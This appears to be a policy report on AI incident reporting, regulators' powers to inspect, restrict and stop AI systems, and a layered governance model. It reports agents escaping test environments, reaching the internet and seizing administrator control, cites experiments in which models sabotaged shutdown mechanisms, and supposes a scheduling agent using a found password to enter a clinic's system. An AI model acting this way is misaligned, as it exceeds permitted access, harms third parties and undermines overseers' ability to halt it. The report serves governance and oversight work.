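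Deadlines can shorten the delay when a company knows about an event but hasn't reported it. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach of Australia's health statistics portal to tell the government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A short deadline for a first notice, with the full analysis to follow, would deal with this problem if the event was reportable.

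### Near misses

The main argument for reporting near misses is that they outnumber harmful events, so a regulator can learn of a weakness sooner. Suppose a weakness lets agents out of their test environments, and one escape in 500 does serious harm. If companies had to report only harm, the regulator would receive its first report after 500 escapes on average. With near-miss reports, it could learn of the weakness from the first escape. Hoefer adds that these reports, taken together, would show which safeguards catch failures and which alarming behaviours in tests rarely have consequences. Other dangerous industries routinely collect near-miss reports, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for AI.

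Some researchers count near misses as incidents. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, include events that "did or could have caused harm". This definition is very hard to apply, since almost any error by an agent with wide permissions could have caused harm. The federal guidance uses a narrower test, a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident, but still leaves a lot to the company's judgement.

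A serious objection is that the reports would overload officials. If companies reported 30,000 events a year, a number consistent with the Axios count, and officials spent an hour on each, reading them would take about 18 people working full time, or about a seventh of the AI Office's staff. Most of the reports would describe failed attempts in sealed tests, and officials who read hundreds of them would probably get used to dismissing them. The federal guidance recommends that companies score events by severity but leaves the scoring system for future work.

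Companies also have reason to fear that a candid report would be used against them in court. It might show when engineers first saw a problem and which safeguards they knew to be weak. Hoefer points out that this information is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next accident. The Commission's reporting template for general-purpose models makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This gives companies only modest protection, because a plaintiff does not need an admission if the report contains the facts.

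US aviation has protected pilots who report near misses for decades. Pilots send their reports to NASA, which removes names before sharing them, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. Legal protection is easier to justify for a near miss than for an accident, because a near miss leaves no victim who might need the report as evidence for a claim. But removing names would not work as well for AI. There are thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so anyone in the industry could probably guess whose agent a detailed report described.

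Detailed reports also contain other people's secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. The list includes the agent's memory and every access to it, its tools, how much autonomy it had, and the messages it exchanged with other agents. All of this would be useful to both investigators and thieves. The experts warned that reports could leak data and that attackers might target the reporting system itself. A regulator's database of hundreds of unrepaired weaknesses would be a very attractive target.

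Leaving the detailed records with the company avoids this only if the company keeps them. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, a period that could end before anyone notices a slowly prepared attack. The state laws are weaker on this point. They require developers to report incidents but do not specify what evidence to keep, as LaRoche (2026) observes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*.

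The objections to reporting every odd event are much stronger than the objections to reporting serious near misses. A workable rule would require a prompt individual report whenever an agent gets past a control, even if it does no harm, and only periodic totals for attempts that controls blocked. The expired password would go into the totals. The rule would have required at least two individual reports on OpenAI's agents before July, one for reaching the internet in late May and another for taking administrator control of an internal service in June. The trigger should be a fact that a machine or a junior employee can check, such as whether an agent gained administrator rights. If staff first had to judge an event significant, the June report would never have gone out.

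### Databases and categories

Without such a rule, most public knowledge of AI incidents comes from databases that gather news stories and submissions. The crowdsourced AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents drawn from 5,300 reports by October 2025. It accepts alleged harm and near harm. The OECD's monitor follows reputable news media and applies the OECD's stricter definition of an incident. AIAAIC requires that an event has become public and amounted to a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. An event can therefore appear in one database but not another, and their totals are not comparable.

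Databases also classify the incidents they collect. Some schemes record why an incident happened. Goals, Methods, and Failures, for example, records what the system was for, what technology it used and what went wrong technically. Other schemes record the harm. A framework from Georgetown's CSET, for example, separates tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm. The first kind of scheme would classify the hospital case as a scheduling system issuing a wrong command, and the second would classify it as a harm to health. Sidhu and colleagues see no problem with using several schemes at once, because the schemes serve different purposes, whereas conflicting legal definitions create difficulties for companies. The AI Incident Database hosts several schemes but has not applied any of them to all its records. Categories also become outdated, and a scheme based on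 the technologies of fifteen years ago would put most of today's systems under "other".

Nobody has settled what counts as one incident. If an update makes the same agent fail in ten hospitals on one morning, a database could record one incident or ten. A regulator can avoid this problem by asking for the number of distinct faults, which is more useful for finding causes, and the number of places where each fault did damage, which is more useful for measuring harm.

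### From reports to rates

Suppose a regulator received 200 reports about an agent last year and 400 this year. It is tempting to conclude that the agent has become twice as dangerous, but the number of reports *R* is the product of three things:

$$R = N \times r \times s$$

Here *N* is the amount of use, *r* the true rate of incidents and *s* the share of incidents that somebody reports. If people ran 100 million sessions with the agent last year and 300 million this year, the reported rate fell from 2.0 to 1.33 per million sessions. Dividing that by the share reported gives the true rate:

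$$r = \frac{R}{N \times s}$$

The regulator rarely knows *s*, and the conclusion depends on it. The table assumes that companies reported 10% of incidents last year.

| Share reported this year | True rate last year, per million | True rate this year, per million | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 6.7 | The agent became much safer |
| 10% | 20 | 13.3 | Somewhat safer |
| 6.7% | 20 | 20 | No change |
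| 4% | 20 | 33 | Much more dangerous |

All four rows fit the same 400 reports. The New York and Illinois laws will probably raise the share reported when they take effect in 2027, and publicity after a large incident might also raise it. A jump in reports next year would therefore be weak evidence that AI systems had become worse, while a fall could mean that a company's monitoring had deteriorated.

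A regulator can estimate what share of events companies report if it has a separate source of information about them. Suppose its files contain 120 reports of agents logging in without permission, and outside researchers independently find 40 such events, 10 of which are already in the files. The companies have reported 25% of the events the researchers found, which suggests about 480 events in all. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The method assumes that researchers are no more likely to find reported events than unreported ones. If conspicuous events are more likely both to be reported and to be found by researchers, the overlap will be too large and the estimate of the total too low.

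Regulators also need to choose the unit of use carefully. A session in which a chatbot answers one question is not comparable to one in which an agent takes a thousand actions overnight. If sessions get longer, incidents per session can rise while incidents per action fall. Serious incidents may also be rare enough for chance to affect the yearly count noticeably. If the true average is three a year, six or more will occur in about one year in twelve even if the system doesn't change.

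### Testing the databases against better data

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to solve these problems with methods from disease surveillance, where officials are used to late and incomplete reports. They proposed that each type of AI incident passes through up to six phases. At first there are no known cases, then rare ones, then a rapid increase. The incidents then become endemic, meaning persistently common, first without effective countermeasures and later with them, and may finally become rare again. Each phase calls for different action from a regulator, such as watching for early signs or requiring audits.

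To work out the phase, the researchers corrected the monthly number of incidents for reporting delays, divided it by a measure of use, and adjusted for media attention. They then used statistical models to find when the pattern changed. Driverless cars made a good test because California requires companies to report every collision during testing within ten days and their mileage each year. The researchers could therefore compare the AI Incident Database, which depends largely on news reports, with a mandatory record.

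The two hardly matched. Over 85 months the correlation between them was 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for the delay in news coverage raised it only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant. The researchers then assigned a phase to each month from each source separately. The sources agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, comes out at

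$$\kappa = \frac{0.153 - 0.097}{1 - 0.097} \approx 0.06$$

where 1 would be perfect agreement. In more than half of the months the database had no incidents at all, while California recorded at least one collision in every month.

This is strong evidence against using news-based counts to follow trends, although the two sources partly cover different events. California's record includes minor bumps that no newspaper would cover, so a database of newsworthy crashes could fail to match it and still be a fair guide to severe crashes, which the study did not test separately. The finding on safety is also uncertain, because it rests on a decline that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.274). Incidents in the database fell by 0.023 per million miles each month while the raw count stayed flat, and Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that growing use, not growing danger, explains the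 number of incidents. But the data are also compatible with no change in the rate.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should decide the phase, with the statistics as one input. To show how this might work, they read the database's reports on driverless cars and picked out three turning points, including Cruise's entry into the Californian market and its withdrawal in 2023 after an accident. Their reasoning is sensible, but they already had the official record, so the test was not blind. A panel that had never seen that record would be a better check.

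The researchers also applied the method to 296 incidents involving deepfakes, for which no official record exists. They estimated use from the number of "stars", a kind of bookmark, that eight deepfake programs had received on the software site GitHub. The adjusted risk rose in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. This timing was robust to different assumptions, but stars are a poor measure of use, and the phase assigned to the period depended on the classification scheme. The full six-phase version labelled it "endemic and mitigated", but the researchers preferred "unmitigated" because they knew of no measure that had reduced the risk at a structural level. A regulator would need to know which label was right to judge whether its countermeasures were working.

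Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, used the AI Incident Database to study whether companies do what the rules require once a system is in use. From 1,365 records they selected 480 incidents between 2020 and 2026, leaving out scams, deliberate misuse and other cases of little relevance. They then used software to search each record for keywords that would indicate compliance with provisions of the AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary NIST framework. The search found no evidence of the AI Act's post-market monitoring in 77.1% of the incidents. It also found no evidence of a formal report in 82.9% of the incidents to which the reporting duty seemed relevant.

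These percentages describe what appears in public records, mostly news stories. A company can monitor its system closely without any journalist mentioning it, and reports to a regulator are often confidential. The researchers say they were not making legal findings, but they classify missing evidence of monitoring as "non-compliance". For nearly all these incidents, that label cannot be literally true, because the Act's monitoring and reporting duties for high-risk systems did not apply before August 2026.

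Companies' own monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents. Outsiders such as journalists, users and researchers found the other 456. The study rated 87.5% of the internally detected incidents as at least partly compliant with the monitoring duty, against 5.3% of the rest. Mumtaz and colleagues warn that the 24 may come from unusually well-run companies. A more basic problem is that they used the detection method as one input when coding compliance with the monitoring duty. An incident caught by internal monitoring was therefore likely to count as evidence of monitoring, so the gap between the two rates results at least partly from how compliance was measured.

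The figure of 24 in 480 is also a poor guide to how often companies catch their own failures, because problems that a company finds and fixes quietly seldom reach a public database. In Microsoft's internal records, automated monitors reported about 62% of the incidents in its generative AI services, whereas internal monitoring detected 5% of the 480 here. The two figures cover different kinds of failure, but much of the difference probably comes from which incidents each source leaves out.

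## Permitting in stages, investigating and stopping

A regulator who believes a report still has to decide what to do about it, usually before anyone knows the cause. The options range from permitting a system's use in stages to ordering its provider to switch it off. Any of them can be a mistake, because the system may turn out to have been safe.

| Measure | Example | Legal basis | Evidence needed | Cost if the system was safe |
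|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged permission | Utah's AI prescribing pilot | A law that forbids the activity without permission | Good results at the previous stage | People wait longer for a useful service |
| Information request | The AI Office's letters to OpenAI and Anthropic | AI Act, Article 91 | A reason to ask | Staff time on both sides |
| Inspection | An AI Office evaluation of a model | AI Act, Article 92 | Documents that leave the question open, or an expert warning | More staff time, and a risk of leaking trade secrets |
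| Restriction of use | California's freeway ban on Waymo | The state's power to license driverless cars | A repeated fault in one setting | Lost service in that setting |
| Recall | Waymo's recalls of November 2026 | Vehicle-safety law; for AI systems in the EU, Article 79 | A defect that every copy shares | Repairs, or no service until a repair exists |
| Order to stop | The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 | Export controls | A serious danger that milder measures cannot contain | Every user loses the service |

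Severe measures need better evidence because they cost more when they are wrong. Suppose a measure costs *C*, a real fault would do damage *L* if nobody acted, and the chance that the fault is real is *p*. If the measure would prevent the damage, it is worth taking when

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Pausing the hospital's scheduling agent for a day might cost $10,000 in overtime and prevent $500,000 of harm, so a 2% chance of a real fault would justify it. Switching off the underlying model for all its customers might cost $10 million and prevent $50 million of harm, so the chance of a fault would have to be 20%. Regulators seldom know these numbers well, but even rough estimates help them avoid waiting for proof before taking a cheap precaution.

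### Staged permission

Under staged permission, a regulator allows a small amount of closely supervised use, looks at the results and then allows more. This requires a law that forbids the activity without permission. Many countries have such laws for driving and prescribing medicine, but neither the US nor the EU has one for running a general-purpose agent.

Singapore has used this method for driverless cars. A car must pass safety assessments before it may use the roads. The Land Transport Authority sets these assessments with a university test centre and takes advice from the traffic police. During trials a human operator may be on board to take over. Under a provisional standard, Technical Reference 68, developers must name the people accountable for a car throughout its life and have procedures for discovering failures, escalating them and deciding whether the car is still fit for the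 road. Provisional standards suit a technology whose best design is still unsettled, because the authorities can revise them as trials produce results.

The 2021 edition assumes a car that never needs a human driver, so it gives no guidance on how a person and the car should share control. Yet the early trials depend on shared control, because the operator on board is the main protection if the software fails.

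Singapore's drone rules are more specific about what a permit covers. An organisation that wants to fly repeatedly must first settle the location, time, height and type of its flights, and how it will respond to an accident. A permit for a software agent could likewise list the systems the agent may enter, the actions it may take and the plan for undoing them.

Utah's pilot shows how a regulator can loosen supervision in fixed steps. Since 5 October 2026, Utah has allowed an AI from Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes the steps. The error rates below come from the rule that *n* trials without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of about 3/*n*.

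| Patients | What the physician does | When a mistake comes to light | Error rate that a clean record cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription | Before it reaches the patient | 3%, after 100 patients |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards | After it reaches the patient | 0.6%, after 500 patients |
| From 501 | Checks a weekly sample | Perhaps never | Depends on the size of the sample |

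An undetected error rate of 0.6% may be tolerable for skin creams but would be alarming for heart drugs. The number of patients at each stage should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake can do. The weekly sample is also slow to reveal rare errors. If the AI made one mistake in 200 prescriptions and the physician checked 50 a week, the physician would have about a 22% chance of finding a mistake in any given week and a 92% chance over ten weeks. By then, many patients might have had the wrong cream.

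The first stage depends on the physician paying attention. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how governments halt dangerous technology, draws on research showing that people tend to defer to automated systems and lose vigilance when a process rarely needs them to act. A hundred approvals in a row could mean that the AI prescribes well or that the physician has stopped checking. A regulator could find out by adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the queue and counting how many the physician rejects.

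If the company updated its model after the 500th patient, the regulator should return the new version to an earlier stage until it had a clean record of its own.

### Asking questions and inspecting

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission increasingly strong powers over providers of general-purpose models. Article 91 allows the Commission, acting through its AI Office, to demand documents and information. If those prove insufficient, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model itself. Under Article 93, it can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

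The AI Office took the first enforcement step on 24 August 2026 by sending letters under the AI Act. According to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, the letters went to more than thirty recipients on two tracks, one on safety and security and the other on copyright and transparency. A misleading answer can bring a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

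In October it became clear that the AI Office had sent requests to two of the companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, about incidents in which their agents had entered other organisations' systems (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office had found these insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, did not name the companies when she spoke in Dublin on 14 October, but she said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

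Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Those who doubt it cite Article 2, which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both companies' agents were being tested when they escaped, so on this reading the AI Office has no authority over the incidents.

There are also some good arguments that the exemption does not apply. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale or use. That word would seem to have no purpose if the exemption removed all development from the Act. OpenAI had also released one of the models involved in the Hugging Face intrusion that month. A weaker argument is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, which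 do not include escapes.

The AI Office may be able to get its answers without winning this dispute, because how a company contains and monitors its models is relevant to the models it already sells in Europe, whatever the legal status of one test. A fine for the incidents themselves would be much harder to defend. If the exemption does cover the incidents, the EU's rules would not apply at the stage where the most serious known incidents of 2026 began.

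American officials have had to use powers from other areas of law. Dempsey reports in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August, asking it to preserve its records because it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. Dempsey dates Alabama's subpoena to 20 August, a few days earlier than other accounts do. California's attorney general served a subpoena on 30 September as part of an investigation into several incidents.

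An information request is a sensible first step because it does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. Its weakness is that the company writes the answers. Inspectors can compare those answers with logs or run their own tests, but this takes staff, and the AI Office has few.

### Restricting Waymo's cars, and recalling them

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several of them had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which reported no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Its cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

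Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), which described these events, also reported the company's safety figures. Waymo found that, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

The ban and the figures are compatible. An average over 270 million miles reflects ordinary driving and is almost no help in judging how the cars handle a rare situation such as a closed freeway. If every Waymo car mishandled every closure, the average would barely change until one of them hit a road crew. The cars also share software, so the same mistake in several of them suggests a fault in all of them, whereas mistakes by several careless human drivers would be little evidence about other drivers. California acted before anyone was injured, and its evidence was good enough for a restriction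 this narrow.

The figures matter for deciding how wide the restriction should be. If California had banned the cars from city streets as well, many passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead. If Waymo's average holds for those trips, there would have been more than five times as many injury crashes on them. Even the freeway ban could do some harm this way, but nobody can calculate how much without separate crash figures for freeways. California ought to require those figures, along with tests at simulated closures, before lifting the ban. The 82% is Waymo's own estimate, and it depends on which human drivers the cars are compared with.

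A recall covers a defective product wherever it is, and for a driverless car it may mean only a software update. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) noted that one of the two recalls had no fix yet. Until a fix exists, a recall can protect people only by limiting what the product does. In the EU, Article 79 of the AI Act lets a national authority order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a risky AI system within at most 15 working days. That is far too slow for an agent that is deleting files, though it may be quick enough for a biased hiring tool.

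### Detecting quickly and stopping slowly

OpenAI's incident of 20 September 2026 shows that a company can notice a problem promptly and still be slow to stop it. An agent in training reached the internet, which it was not supposed to do, and OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop it, according to the company's incident report (Stan, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, 2026). A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a rule that staff must pause a run at once if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

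| What happened | Time after the agent's first successful query |
|---|---|
| Monitoring raised an alert | About 12 minutes |
| A staff member acknowledged it | About 15 minutes |
| The 30-minute limit expired | About 42 minutes |
| Staff stopped the run by hand | About 2 hours 42 minutes |

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the alert came "within 15 minutes", which fits Stan's more exact figure. The run should have stopped automatically but did not. Staff then took about two hours longer than OpenAI's rule allowed.

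Detection took 12 minutes, compared with 68 days earlier in the year. But more than 90% of the time the agent was at large came after the alert, so even instant detection would have shortened the episode by only those 12 minutes.

The company has since built a central system for halting jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds "of a decision to intervene". This cannot be compared with the two and a half hours, which included the time staff took to decide. With the same alert, an agent would still run for about 43 minutes if staff used their full 30 minutes, and for just under 16 minutes if they decided to intervene as soon as they acknowledged the alert.

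Model output stops if Control Room itself fails, which would have helped on 20 September. But Control Room covers OpenAI's research work, not the products its customers use. Stopping a model's output also doesn't undo what the agent has already done, such as putting code on another company's servers.

A regulator should therefore ask a provider how long it takes to detect a problem, to decide what to do and to halt the system, with a separate time for each. It should also ask for the results of unannounced drills, because a halt time measured in a demonstration, with staff ready at their desks, would be of little use.

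After the incident, OpenAI paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. Kahn reports that before restarting, the company had to confirm that it had closed the gap and then have people attack the system again. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*. The company abandoned that particular run and planned a new one.

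OpenAI set these conditions and also judged whether it had met them, which it seems to accept is not enough. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argues that structured safety documents should be required before any training of this kind continues, but concedes that they cannot yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI was requiring one review before a model moved from research to use by staff and another before release, a form of staged permission in which the company regulates itself.

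### The argument of *The Law of Stop*

Perez argues that most of the difficulty in stopping an AI system lies in deciding who may stop it and when, and that talk of a "kill switch" makes stopping it sound like an engineering task. Anyone creating a power to stop a system has to settle what can physically be halted and at what risk, who may order a halt, what evidence justifies the order, and whose knowledge counts in making or contesting it.

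The US order of June 2026 went wrong on the last three. On 12 June, citing national security, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Officials pointed to a method of getting round the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models could do much the same. It trained a filter to block the method, then restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. The shutdown itself worked, but hundreds of millions of people used the service, and the two sides never agreed on what evidence would justify stopping it.

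Older technologies show why the answers differ. Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator, because the danger is visible and stopping is usually safe. Even so, when a man was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026, riders walked past him for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped it, and he later died. In a chemical plant, an abrupt halt can cause the leak it was meant to prevent, so trained staff shut the plant down in sequence. Halting one train affects every train behind it. An AI agent's work is spread over models, tools and cloud services that belong to different companies, so stopping it may combine these difficulties, and the agent may also act against the stop.

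The evidence that AI systems resist shutdown is mixed. Perez cites an experiment of more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Putting the order to allow shutdown in the developer's standing instructions made most of them more likely to resist. But experimenters had designed these situations to provoke resistance. In a set of realistic, harmless scenarios the figure was about 16%, among the lowest for any kind of misbehaviour tested. An agent can also shut down when it should not. One shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

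Perez concludes that an operator can stop an agent whatever the model writes, because the model only produces text and an ordinary program turns that text into actions. The operator can stop that program by cancelling a password, closing an account or cutting a connection. This works only if the agent cannot reach those controls, but in June OpenAI's agents took administrator control of an internal service. There must also be a way to verify who sent a stop command.

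To see how often anyone stops harmful AI, Perez had two language models from rival companies independently classify about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 cases he kept, nobody stopped the system. For deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring, intervention was usually technically possible, but no one had clear authority to intervene. For vehicles, robots and agents, the technical means were mostly missing.

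The contrast between the two groups is more believable than the 80% figure, because a database built on news stories probably leaves out many successful stops. Deciding whether a stop would have been possible also means judging something that never happened, and two language models may make the same mistakes when doing so.

Perez surveyed 40 AI laws and other instruments from the US, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve, or when the system may run again. The AI Act, for example, requires that people can interrupt a high-risk system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", and requires deployers to suspend a system they have reason to think dangerous. Perez objects that the Act does not settle who may order a suspension or on what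 evidence. This objection is a little harsh, given the authorities' powers under Article 79, but those powers are too slow for an emergency.

He proposes reform in two layers. The first would require companies to keep a working way to stop an agent at every point where stopping it is possible. It would also give a public authority emergency power over the infrastructure that agents run on, such as data centres, and give regulators and independent evaluators a right to the evidence. He assumes that some stops will fail, so the second layer would require backup channels, ways of managing without AI, and plans for repairing the damage.

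The emergency power is the riskiest part because a data centre hosts many customers. An official trying to halt a chatbot could cut off the wrong machines and interrupt access to a hospital's records. Perez recognises the danger of stopping too much as well as too little. An easier way to get part of what he wants is to require permission first. California could take Waymo off the freeways quickly because it already licensed the cars, but nobody had licensed OpenAI's agents, so no authority had a permit to suspend.

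### What the US bills would add

No AI-specific US federal law gives an official the power to halt a running system. An executive order of June 2026 recognised the risks of agents but stated that it did not authorise compulsory approval of new models. Bills in Congress would go further. Stan describes the two simplest, along with an order in which California's governor directs state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and check regularly that it works. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in December 2026, compares three larger proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

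| Proposal | Who could stop a system | What else it would add | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Homeland Security secretary | Power to order a slowdown instead of a shutdown | Introduced in July |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The companies | None reported | Blocked in the Senate in September |
| FRONTIER Act | The government, by blocking a model | No binding federal safety standards | Revised version put forward |
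| MONITOR Act | The government, by blocking a model | Approval before an advanced model's release | Put forward |
| SAFE AI Act | The government, by blocking a model | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions against others; possible limits on how fast abilities grow | Discussion draft |

The Kill Switch Act specifies who may order a stop, which was Perez's question, but it is less certain that the order would work. Experts whom Stan cites point out that large models run in data centres around the world, built so that no single failure can take them down, and that a company might not control all of them.

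The MONITOR Act would bring something like staged permission to advanced models, but only at release. OpenAI's agents got out in July and September during testing and training, so a rule about release would not have applied. Government evaluators inside the company, as in the SAFE AI Act, would have had a better chance of noticing the problem. One of them might have seen the alert of 27 June and asked why the test was still running. Liability would also give developers a reason to stop a doubtful run early, since they would have to pay for any damage it caused to others.

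None of the three larger proposals would override stronger state laws, so California could keep its own rules. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028.

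## Gasser and Almeida's layered model

The bills before Congress would bind companies only in the United States. Rules that span countries need some plan for dividing the work. Urs Gasser, a legal scholar, and Virgilio Almeida, a computer scientist, proposed an early and often cited one while both were at Harvard. Their five-page article, *A Layered Model for AI Governance* (2017), sorts the instruments of governance, from technical standards to laws, into three layers. AI systems at the time mostly did one narrow job each, such as playing a game or finding patterns in a CT scan.

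### Three challenges and what they require

Policy debates about AI tend to list issues such as privacy, safety and lost jobs. Gasser and Almeida look instead for structural challenges that make all these issues hard to deal with, and ask what a governance system would need to meet those challenges.

Gasser and Almeida begin with the information asymmetry between developers and the people who use or regulate their systems. Governance therefore needs ways to improve everyone's understanding of AI in the settings where people use it.

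Normative consensus, meaning agreement on what AI systems ought to do, is difficult to reach because the same system can bring both benefits and risks and values differ between countries. Governance therefore needs forums where people can weigh these benefits and risks together. It also has to let countries keep different rules that still work with one another, which Gasser and Almeida call interoperability.

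Even with full understanding and agreement, governments may lack effective ways to deal with a complex technology whose effects are uncertain. Gasser and Almeida call this a government mismatch. They state no separate requirement for addressing it, but conclude from all three challenges that commands from a single state will not be enough. They want many actors to share responsibility and combine different instruments, within existing law and human rights.

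Information asymmetry explains only part of what went wrong in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI did not understand what its agents were doing either. Even if OpenAI had shared everything it knew in June 2026, a regulator would have received an alert that the company had misread. Gasser and Almeida's requirement is broad enough to cover this problem, because they ask for better collective understanding as well as disclosure. But they propose instruments that would mostly help outsiders examine a system, and they make nobody responsible for working out what its developers have missed.

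### Where the idea of layers comes from

Layering is a form of modularity, the division of a complex system into parts that people can work on separately. Gasser and Almeida draw on Yoo's *Protocol Layering and Internet Policy* (2013), which explains that designers put tasks that depend heavily on one another into the same module and keep the connections between modules few and simple. For example, if twelve tasks all affect each other, there are 66 pairs to check after any change. If a designer can group them into three stacked modules of four, with one connection between adjacent modules, there are 20 links to check, 18 inside the modules and two between them.

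Modules also hide information from one another. A computer can use a laser or an inkjet printer in the same way, as long as the computer and the printer follow the same data format. In a layered system, the modules form a stack, and each layer serves the one above and interacts only with the layers next to it.

The usual example of a layered model is the Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) model, a seven-layer plan for computer networks from the late 1970s. Yoo compares such networks to the postal system. An employee puts a memo in an internal envelope, the mail room puts that in a postal envelope, and the postal service puts that in a container. At the other end, each party unwraps its own layer and passes on the rest unread. The postal service could switch from lorries to trains without the employee noticing.

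Gasser and Almeida's other precedent is David Clark's *Characterizing Cyberspace* (2010), which divides cyberspace into layers of people, information, logical building blocks such as software services, and physical equipment. Clark, a former chief designer of the internet's protocols, points out that these layers depend on each other less strictly than network layers do. For example, people use information but also create it. Attackers can strike at any layer, so defenders have to understand all of them.

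AI governance resembles Clark's model much more than the OSI model. Laws change what engineers build, and technical limits restrict what a law can sensibly require. Hiding information between layers is useful in a network but a drawback in AI governance, because a regulator who treated the technical layer as a black box would again face the information asymmetry that Gasser and Almeida set out to reduce.

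### The three layers

Gasser and Almeida place their layers between society and AI applications. The table gives them from the top down.

| Layer | What it covers | Instruments in the article |
|---|---|---|
| Social and legal | Creating institutions and deciding who is responsible for what | Existing national and international law; a proposed agency that would define AI, certify systems and exempt some research from strict liability (paying for damage without being at fault) |
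| Ethical | Concerns that apply to every kind of AI | Principles drawn from human rights; general principles from the IEEE, an engineers' association |
| Technical | Algorithms and data | Principles of responsibility, explainability, accuracy, auditability and fairness; a social impact statement; rules for handling data |

The lower two layers overlap, because fairness is on the technical list and equal treatment is an ethical principle. Gasser and Almeida write, for example, that an insurer's AI violates the principle of equal or fair treatment if it charges a group of people more because of their gender or age. Yet many countries let insurers charge young drivers more. An engineer cannot make the software fair until somebody has decided which price differences are acceptable, and that decision takes the consensus that Gasser and Almeida say is hard to find.

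They also propose that standards and principles for algorithms come first, and that countries legislate in the medium and long term, once AI applications are mature. Events have roughly followed this order. In *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field*, a chapter completed in March 2024, Gasser describes several hundred sets of ethical principles followed by hundreds of legislative and regulatory measures. The EU partly reversed the order, passing the AI Act while standards bodies were still writing the technical standards that would help companies comply.

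Legislating later is harder because industries have by then formed around the technology, as Collingridge described. It is also hard to say when an agent is mature if its provider replaces the underlying model every few months. Until legislators decide that an agent is mature, companies can ignore the principles without penalty.

Gasser and Almeida suggest that a global oversight body could be "the curator of global principles and emerging norms" while no international legal framework for AI exists. It could be a multistakeholder committee of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. As curator, the committee could collect, compare and update principles, but Gasser and Almeida do not give it any power to inspect companies or give them orders.

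### An agent that enters another firm's systems

Suppose a patient needs an earlier appointment, and the hospital's scheduling agent finds a password for a private clinic's booking system in an old email. The agent logs in, moves one of the clinic's patients to a later date and takes the freed slot. Nobody at the hospital told it to do this. The instruments that apply to this case fit Gasser and Almeida's three layers fairly easily, but each depends on something from another layer.

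| Layer | Instruments | What they need from another layer |
|---|---|---|
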